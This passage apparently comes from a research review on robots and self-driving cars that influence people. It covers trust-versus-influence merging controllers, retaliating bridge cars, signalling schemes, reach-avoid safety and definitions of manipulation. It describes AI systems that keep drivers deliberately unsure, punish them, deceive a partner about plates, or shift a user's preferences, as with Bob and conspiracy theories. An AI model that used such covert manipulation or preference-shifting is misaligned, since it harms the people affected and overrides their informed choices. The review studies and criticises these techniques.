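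*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian et al., 2026) presents a controller that weighs influence against trust. The controller keeps the two hidden variables but gives them narrower meanings. The slow variable φ ranges from 0 (the driver thinks the car is assertive) to 1 (the driver thinks it is defensive). The fast variable z is the weight the driver currently puts on progress and on safety. A driver who thinks the car is defensive shifts weight towards progress and becomes harder to merge in front of.

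BAIT tracks φ and z with a particle filter, which represents a belief as a collection of weighted guesses. The filter keeps 20 guesses about φ and, for each of them, 50 guesses about z. At every step, the guesses about φ drift slightly, and each guess about z moves halfway towards the strategy that its φ implies. The filter then gives more weight to the guesses about z that best explain the driver's last few actions. These actions are only indirect evidence of φ, so the filter also uses the car's own recent movements. For example, if the car has just merged aggressively, the driver has probably become less confident that it will yield.

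The planner samples 100 possible action sequences and predicts how each would change φ. It scores them with

belief cost = β · influence cost + (1 − β) · trust cost

influence cost = 0.8(1 − H)² + 0.2φ²

trust cost = 0.9H² + 0.1(1 − φ)²

where H is the entropy of the driver's belief about whether the car will yield. Three values of φ show what each cost favours:

| φ | Influence cost | Trust cost |
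|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (driver expects assertiveness) | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 (driver is unsure) | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 (driver expects the car to yield) | 0.39 | 0.20 |

With β = 1, the influence setting, the car tries to keep the driver unsure of its intentions. With β = 0, the trust setting, it tries to make its intentions clear and preferably accommodating. An adaptive mode can switch settings between encounters. It uses influence when fewer than 60 percent of the last five merges succeeded or when φ is above 0.7, and trust otherwise.

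A limit on task risk takes priority over both costs. For each sequence, the planner predicts a task cost that covers collisions and failed merges, then adds one standard deviation. If the total exceeds a threshold, the planner adds a penalty of one billion, which in practice rules the sequence out. Mun and colleagues call this a hard constraint, but if all 100 sequences exceeded the threshold, they would all get the same penalty and the planner would choose among them by belief cost.

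In simulation, each driver met the car 20 times in a row. Drivers covered 22 percent less distance with the influence mode than with the trust mode, and the adaptive mode fell in between. Mun and colleagues then tested a car that was assertive but predictable, and drivers got as far with it as with the trust mode. The researchers concluded that influence depends on unpredictability and not on whether drivers expect the car to yield.

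That conclusion follows from how the researchers programmed the simulated driver. Citing the earlier studies by Sagheb and colleagues, they made the driver turn cautious whenever it was uncertain enough about the car, and aggressive whenever it stayed fairly certain for six steps. The rule applied whatever the driver was certain of, so even a driver who was sure that the car would not yield became aggressive, although the merge game suggests that such a driver should give way. The simulation therefore can't show that unpredictability is necessary, because the researchers built that assumption into the driver.

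### What 30 drivers thought of it

The user study doesn't depend on that assumption. Thirty people used a steering wheel and pedals to drive alongside the simulated car, with 20 consecutive encounters per mode. With the trust mode, they got further along the road as the session went on, having learned that the car would let them through. The adaptive mode held them back significantly more than the trust mode did (p < .01), and about as much as the influence mode (p = .811). Their median ratings on a seven-point scale were:

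| | Trust mode | Adaptive mode | Influence mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the car to behave safely | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Felt comfortable | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Felt tense or uneasy | 3 | 5 | 5 |

People trusted the adaptive mode significantly more than the influence mode (p = .0128, against a threshold of .0167). Its median trust rating was still only 3, below the middle of the scale, so people distrusted the adaptive car less but did not trust it. They were also significantly less comfortable with it than with the trust mode, and found it harder to anticipate (4 compared with 6, p = .003).

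The study left out the earlier entropy method because it had performed about as well as the influence mode in simulation. The finding that BAIT earns more trust than earlier methods therefore relies on the influence mode as a substitute for them.

It is also unclear why the adaptive mode worked. In this mode, the car drives more aggressively after people stop letting it in and less aggressively once they let it in again. People may have yielded because they couldn't predict the car, or because they noticed that blocking it made the next few encounters worse.

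Mun and colleagues also ran the adaptive mode on a small electric vehicle, which merged in front of another driven by a person. The driver consistently yielded over ten encounters. This shows that the controller can run in real time on a vehicle, but the test included no other controller for comparison and relied on high-precision satellite positioning.

"Long-term" in this research means a few dozen encounters in quick succession. In the driving study by Sagheb and colleagues, each encounter began as soon as the last one ended. Over months, people might learn how often an unpredictable car gives way, or become so wary of it that they avoid it altogether.

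### Retaliating openly

A robot can also keep its influence by responding to how people treat it, in a way they can easily learn. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee et al., 2019) tested this with an online game in which a person and a self-driving car arrive at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge. The car that starts closer has the right of way. People earned 13 cents per round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took. They could therefore gain by "bullying" the self-driving car, driving onto the bridge when it had the right of way and forcing it to back off.

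With 18 people, the car always backed off and then carried on as before. With another 37, it also backed off, but honked and retaliated in the next round. It drove onto the bridge first and crawled across until the person could earn no more than 2 cents. Cooper and colleagues call this a Stackelberg punishment. The car picks the policy that is best for itself among those that keep the other player's reward below a set limit, so it punishes without losing more than it has to. After the person behaved well for a round, the car went back to cooperating.

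About 15 percent of people in each group never bullied the car. Among the rest, 14 of the 31 who faced retaliation bullied it only once, while all 16 in the other group bullied it again (p = .0016). One participant wrote that "anything I gained by doing that was quickly lost in the next round." People in the retaliation group were also more likely to call their own driving fair (73 percent compared with 32 percent), and 85 percent of them called the car's driving fair. The horn might explain part of the effect, since the researchers noticed that people didn't understand the car's behaviour without it.

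A Stackelberg car loses influence as people learn that it backs off. The retaliating car also backed off, so it never had to risk a collision, but it gained influence as people learned that it would retaliate. Retaliation requires the car to meet the same driver again. If a driver gains 1 point by refusing to yield and loses 3 to retaliation in the next encounter, the threat deters them only if they think the chance of meeting the car again is above one in three. Cars in a large fleet could share records of drivers, but that would raise privacy concerns. Retaliating by blocking a bridge also delays everyone else who wants to cross.

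### Earning a reputation

A robot can influence people it meets only once if they have seen how it treats others. In *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions* (Neto, Pires and colleagues, 2025), children aged 8 to 10 watched a robot play a game with another child, then played it with the robot themselves. Each player could keep three LEGO bricks or risk them by cooperating. If both cooperated, each ended up with five bricks, but a player who cooperated alone lost all three. Of the 116 children analyzed, 81 percent of those who had seen the robot cooperate then cooperated with it, compared with 36 percent of those who had seen it refuse (p < .001).

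With these rates, a robot that always cooperates in front of the next child averages 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 bricks per round, while one that always refuses gets 3. A robot that has been refusing would average only 1.8 the first time it cooperated, because the child in that round would have seen it refuse, but it would recover the loss within two more rounds. In simulations with these payoffs, two of three simple learning algorithms learned to cooperate without any model of how children judge a robot.

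In this game both players do best by cooperating, so a good reputation only has to reassure people. But in the merge game, the driver would rather not let the car in. A car known for courtesy might then encourage drivers to push ahead, much as the robot in the earlier hallway study did when it gave way.

A robot that gives way doesn't always lose influence, though. In *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence* (Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti, 2021), people estimated lengths on a tablet and could then adjust their answers towards a partner's. When the partner was a humanoid robot that often adopted their estimates, they lost confidence in its competence but did not follow its estimates any less. These effects did not appear when the partner was a computer. Drivers may think of a car as more like a computer than like a humanoid robot.

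Communication can help too. *Cooperating with Machines* (2017) describes a learning algorithm that exchanges simple preset messages with its partner during repeated games. The algorithm established cooperation with people about as well as people did with each other. The interface hid whether the partner was a person or a machine, so the result doesn't show that people would respond as well to a partner they knew was a robot.

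### Announcing the odds

Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025), in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, object that deliberate unpredictability may be "a form of strategic dishonesty". In their alternative, the car announces in advance how often it will give a certain signal, then keeps to those odds. The method comes from Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory.

In their example, a car and a driver reach an intersection together. The driver initially thinks the car will go with probability 0.2, and will drive cautiously only if that probability reaches 0.4. The car can signal by nudging forward. The driver's trust in the signal is 0.6, so the driver's new belief is a weighted average, with 60 percent of the weight on the result of Bayes' rule and 40 percent on the previous belief.

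If the car nudged only when it meant to go, a nudge would raise the driver's belief to 0.68, above the 0.4 needed to make the driver cautious. The car can therefore also nudge in 22 percent of the cases where it means to stop, which lowers the belief to exactly 0.4. Drivers are then cautious in about 38 percent of encounters instead of 20 percent. In simulation, this car had no collisions. A car that wrongly assumed drivers fully trusted it nudged too little to convince them, went ahead anyway, and collided in 20 percent of crossings.

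The policy is public, but each signal is still ambiguous because 47 percent of the nudges come from a car that is about to stop. The simulated drivers knew the odds, and their trust never changed. Real drivers would probably have to learn the odds from experience, and some might trust the signal less after seeing so many cars nudge and then stop. In this example, no signal can make a driver cautious once their trust falls below 0.25.

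## Safety limits on influence and the line between influence and manipulation

A robot that counts on a person giving way is unsafe when the person doesn't. As the first merging comparison showed, a penalty for likely collisions doesn't help if it relies on the same mistaken prediction. A stricter method is to check whether the robot could stay safe under every response by the person within an allowed set.

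### Reach-avoid games

In a reach-avoid game, the robot tries to reach a target, such as the far side of a junction, without ever entering a failure state, such as a collision. The calculation treats the person as an opponent who tries to prevent this with any action in the allowed set. Solving the game gives a value V for every state x:

V(x) = max{ g(x), min{ l(x), min over a_R of max over a_H of V(next x) } }

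Here l(x) is zero or negative at the target, so reaching it counts as success, and g(x) is positive in failure states, so a collision on the way counts as failure even if the robot reaches the target afterwards. The innermost part finds the robot's best action against the person's worst allowed reply. If V(x) is zero or less, the robot can safely reach its target from x, provided the person stays within the allowed set.

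The size of that set determines how cautious the robot is. Suppose a robot car needs three seconds to cross a junction, and a driver is 40 metres away, approaching at 10 metres per second. If the driver might accelerate at up to 3 m/s², they could cover 43.5 metres in that time, so the car has to wait. If the driver would accelerate at no more than 1 m/s², they could cover only 34.5 metres, and the car can go. But if the car assumes the lower limit and the driver accelerates at 3 m/s², they arrive after 2.8 seconds, while the car is still crossing.

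### Narrowing the allowed responses

*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) presents SLIDE (Safely Leveraging Influence in Dynamic Environments), a method that limits which human actions the robot plans for by predicting how the person will respond to the robot's plan. The predictor returns several possible responses with their probabilities. SLIDE discards the improbable ones and assumes the person may take any action in the range that the others cover. Because the predictions depend on the robot's plan, the robot can shrink this range by choosing a plan that people tend to make way for.

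The game's state also includes the robot's current predictions, so the robot can take into account that it will learn more as the person moves. This makes the state too large for an exact solution, so the researchers instead trained the robot by reinforcement learning against a simulated opponent that had to stay within the allowed set.

They tested SLIDE in a simulation where a robot arm and a human arm shared a table with two mugs and two bottles. The simulated person wanted a different kind of object from the robot's, so a robot that reached for a bottle could send the person to a mug. Each method had 1,000 trials:

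| Responses the robot guards against | Collisions | Reached an object | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Anything physically possible | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| A forecast that ignores the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| A forecast that depends on the plan (SLIDE) | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE was about a quarter faster than the next best method. It had 19 collisions, while the two other cautious methods had 14 and 15, a difference that could easily be chance. It narrowed the allowed set mainly when the person was not changing their mind. While they were switching objects, its set was only slightly smaller than the one from the forecast that ignored the plan.

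Pandya and colleagues then tried two kinds of people that the predictor had not learned about. With a stubborn person who never switched objects, the collision rate was 1.8 percent, no worse than before. The stubborn person's movements probably still fell within the allowed set, since SLIDE guards against every likely response, not just the most favorable one. With a person who always went for the object the robot seemed to be reaching for, the rate doubled to 3.8 percent. The researchers suggest switching to the most cautious controller when predictions start to fail. They did not test SLIDE with real people.

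The earlier *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) narrows the set by inferring what type of person the robot has met. In the main example, a car approaches someone crossing a highway, who might be a pedestrian or a much faster Segway rider. The car guards against a type only while its probability is at least 20 percent. An opponent can exploit this by mixing the two styles of movement to stay ambiguous, so the game includes the car's changing beliefs as well as the positions of the car and the person. In one simulation, the car turned left, which prompted the person to move in a way that showed they were on foot. The car could then pass safely in front.

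The guarantee depends on what Hu and colleagues call the inference hypothesis, that the person never does something only a discarded type could do. In a version simple enough to solve exactly, the car had no failures in 1,000 trials while the hypothesis held, and a failure rate of 3.3 percent when the simulated person could break it. In the full version, which was solved only approximately, the failure rate rose from 5.7 to 36.4 percent when the person could break the hypothesis. Failures include leaving the road as well as hitting the person.

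The opponent in those trials had trained specifically to defeat the car. With simulated people who were just heading somewhere, the car failed in 0.5 percent of trials. A car that always guarded against every possibility failed in 5.2 percent of these trials and didn't finish in more than half. But against the opponent that could violate the hypothesis, this more cautious car failed in 8.1 percent of trials, compared with 36.4 percent for the first car.

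### Guarantees that influence can undo

An approximate solution has no built-in guarantee, but researchers can estimate how often it fails by running many simulations. In 20,000 simulations in Hu's *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026), the highway car failed 438 times. From this result, Hu used conformal prediction, a statistical method, to certify that the car is safe in at least 97.3 percent of cases, with a 1 in 100,000 chance that the certificate is wrong. Hu then trained a classifier to recognise starting situations where the car was likely to misjudge the person, so that it would hand over to a human driver or a more cautious backup. In another 20,000 trials that excluded these situations, the car failed 107 times, which raised the certified figure to 99.2 percent. It had misjudged the person in 101 of those failures.

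The certificate assumes that the robot's actions don't change the overall pattern of people's behavior. Hu acknowledges that this assumption may not hold when a robot has substantial influence, and a robot built to influence people is designed to violate it.

A car's safe distance from a pedestrian depends on how pedestrians behave, which depends on how the car drives, which depends on the safe distance. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*. They change the car's driving in rounds, each time adding a margin for how much the change could alter people's behaviour. Suppose 95 percent of pedestrians stay within 1.2 metres of their predicted path. If the next change in driving could shift their paths by at most 0.3 metres, the car allows 1.5 metres, then measures again.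 Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, also adjusts the controller in rounds and reports success rates up to 9.6 percent better than other conformal methods in simulations with two or three agents.

The margin requires a known limit on how strongly people react to a small change in the car's driving. Drivers can react abruptly, for example by yielding once a car is a metre over the line but not at 90 centimetres. A limit large enough to cover such a driver would allow the car to change its driving only in tiny steps.

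### What makes influence manipulative

A robot can avoid every collision and still treat people badly. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed earlier definitions of manipulation and found that they draw on four criteria:

- **Incentive:** changing the person's behaviour or state of mind raises the system's reward in training.
- **Intent:** the system acts as if it had planned how this change would serve its objective. One proposed test is whether it adapts its behaviour to keep the influence going when circumstances change. This makes no claim about consciousness and doesn't excuse the designers.
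- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** the person ends up worse off than they would have been otherwise.

Applied to four robots from earlier sections, the criteria give different answers:

| Robot | Incentive and intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car that edges into a lane | Yes, if it plans through the driver's response | Low | A short delay, or a crash if the driver isn't looking |
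| Kitchen robot that leaves a plate beside its partner | Yes | Moderate | Probably none |
| Car that keeps drivers guessing | Yes | High | Lost time and unease |
| Robot that carries one plate so that its partner does more | Yes | High | Extra work |

These cases differ in whether the influence is covert and whether it causes harm. Any robot that plans how to influence people has both the incentive and the intent to do so, so those two criteria don't distinguish the cases.

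The merging car's influence is the least covert, but it can still do harm. Carroll and colleagues call influence that a person knows about persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if they don't. They also cite a definition of coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable choice. A nudge toward the lane line is a request, since the other driver can refuse it. Once the car is in the lane, that driver has to brake or crash, so a forced merge is closer to coercion than to manipulation. The same is true of the car that blocked the bridge to punish bullies.

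The kitchen robot is harder to classify. Its partner can see the plate but may not realise why it is there. If manipulation has to be harmful, the robot isn't manipulating its partner, because both cooks want the soup served. But some people argue that even helpful influence does harm when it bypasses a person's deliberation, an objection they also raise against making organ donation the default. The robot could avoid most of the problem by saying what it is doing.

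Drivers can tell that the unpredictable car is unpredictable, and in the study of three driving modes they trusted it less for that reason. They may still not know that the unpredictability is meant to make them yield. The strongest objection is to the plate-carrying robot, because it makes its partner believe something false. But a rehabilitation robot could use the same deception to get a patient to exercise more, and the patient could agree to it in advance.

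Covertness and harm are both hard to measure. People asked whether a robot influenced them may say yes because the question suggests it. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) write in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that manipulation can also be open, as in a guilt trip. An example would be a robot that visibly drooped when a person refused to help.

To measure harm, researchers also have to decide what to compare the outcome with. In the earlier merge game, a driver gets 1 by letting the car in and would have got 2 if the car had waited, so the merge leaves the driver worse off by 1. If another human driver would otherwise have forced their way into the same gap, the merge does the driver no harm.

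### When a robot can change what people want

Harm is even harder to define when the robot's actions change the preferences used to judge them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a dynamic reward Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, actions change only the state of the world, s. Here they can also change θ, which stands for whatever affects the person's judgement, including preferences, beliefs and moods:

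probability of (next s, next θ) = T(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)

Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and different ones can disagree about the same action.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially scores a step with conspiracy theories at −100 and a step without them at 10. Seeing the theories turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who scores the same steps at 100 and −100. If the system then leaves Bob alone for a step, his original preferences return.

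Suppose the system judges each step by Bob's preferences at that moment. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and leaving him alone scores 30. The system therefore converts Bob, even though he didn't want this at the start. Judging everything by Bob's final preferences is worse, because it ignores his initial objection completely. Even over a single step, converting him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 10.

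Using Bob's initial preferences protects Bob in this case. But if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned those preferences, it would keep showing the material and would draw Bob back to those beliefs after any change of mind. Following initial preferences can also make someone unhappy. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet, and a system that serves this ambition encourages Derek to write, but Derek ends up hating the life of a poet.

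Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count:

| What the system aims for | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Current preferences at each step | It converts Bob |
| Final preferences | It converts Bob even sooner |
| Initial preferences | It keeps people as they were, or leads Derek into misery |
| The preferences people would have had without the system | It still encourages Derek |
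| Current preferences, without altering how they develop | It often can't do anything |
| Current preferences, looking only one step ahead | It still offers clickbait, and can do less |
| One set of preferences that the designers choose | The designers may choose badly |
| An outcome at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have | Inaction is often the only option that qualifies |

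Every rule in the comparison either permitted undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. The examples are deliberately simple, so they show that each rule can fail, but not how often. The comparison also assumes that the system has an exact model of how people's preferences change, which no robot has.

A better formula may not solve the problem. The paper describes an AI trainer that can nudge a tired person, Diana, off the couch. She objects at first and is glad afterwards. The numbers are the same as in Bob's example, so a rule based only on them has to treat the two cases alike, but many people would approve of the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories.

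The appendix applies the idea to a hypothetical robot in *Overcooked*, which the researchers did not train. The person likes delivering soups but not onions, and comes to enjoy whichever task they do. If θ is how much they like delivering onions, on a scale from 0 to 1, each onion they deliver moves it halfway to 1, so three onions raise it from 0 to 0.875. A soup takes three onions but only one plate, so someone who likes delivering onions has more deliveries to enjoy. A robot that serves the person's current preferences therefore has a reason to block the plates until they give in and fetch onions. A robot that serves their initial preferences might stop them from picking up even one onion, in case they started to like it.

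Planning further ahead can make influence either better or worse. A longer horizon gives a system time to use slower kinds of influence and more time to benefit from them, but it can also reveal drawbacks that a short-sighted system would miss. In the earlier commuting example, only the car that counted future days braked gently.

### The dispute over influencing people

The practical argument for letting robots influence people is that robots that never affect anyone get in the way. A Waymo product director defended assertive driving on these grounds. In the handover and cooking experiments, robots that influenced their partners also made the joint task go better. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that influence can be a system's main purpose, as with a tutor or a therapy chatbot. They also argue that most systems that interact with people will affect their preferences whether or not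 anyone intends it, so refusing to model the effect doesn't prevent it.

This last argument is right about side effects, but it doesn't justify rewarding a robot for producing them. A waiting car and a merging car both affect the driver behind, but only a car rewarded for slowing that driver down has an incentive to find new ways to do it.

Critics worry that influence can undermine people's autonomy. Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue that people can't consent to influence they don't know about, and may fail to resist it when they would want to. Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong make a similar objection to deliberately unpredictable cars.

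A physical body may add to the risk. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) cites healthcare research in which people followed instructions from a robot more readily than from a tablet. It also cites studies that found no difference in trust between a robot and a virtual character or a smart speaker. Most of this research concerns social robots, so it is weak evidence of how drivers would respond to a car.

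Much of the disagreement is about whose reward the robot maximises. A patient using a rehabilitation robot benefits from being pushed and can ask it to stop. A driver in the lane next to an autonomous car didn't choose the car, gains nothing from its faster journey and can't opt out. The courteous car gives weight to that driver's reward, which addresses the objection about harm, but the driver still hasn't consented to being influenced.

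### What the law prohibits

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has banned some AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. It covers a system only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

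This wording does not limit techniques to words or screens, so a robot's movements could count as one. The requirement of significant harm probably excludes most of the examples here, such as carrying two extra plates, but it might cover a feint that made a driver swerve into another car. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that harms that seem trivial individually can add up, as when people lose years to scrolling. A fleet that delayed the same commuters by a few seconds every day would raise a similar question.

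The word "purposefully" is hard to apply to robots that learn. Before the Act was final, Franklin and colleagues proposed identifying purposeful manipulation by incentive, intent and covertness, which would exclude a system that manipulates someone by accident. But a robot can learn a feint that no engineer asked for. *Manipulation and the AI Act* suggests that intention could then be established from the designers' aims, the product's purpose, or effects that someone should have foreseen, as in negligence.

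Cars may fall outside the ban on manipulation. Article 2(2) of the Act as adopted applies only a few of its provisions to high-risk AI in products covered by certain older safety laws, including the rules for approving motor vehicles. The ban isn't one of those provisions. Read literally, Article 2(2) leaves a car's driving software to vehicle law if the software counts as a high-risk safety component. The exception for vehicles would not cover a kitchen or care robot.

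Other laws on manipulation vary in whether they require intent. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. Most American laws against deceptive trading don't require intent either, though courts still treat it as important evidence. These laws protect investors and customers, not other drivers. Ordinary traffic law probably matters more for a merging car, since it already governs who has to give way.
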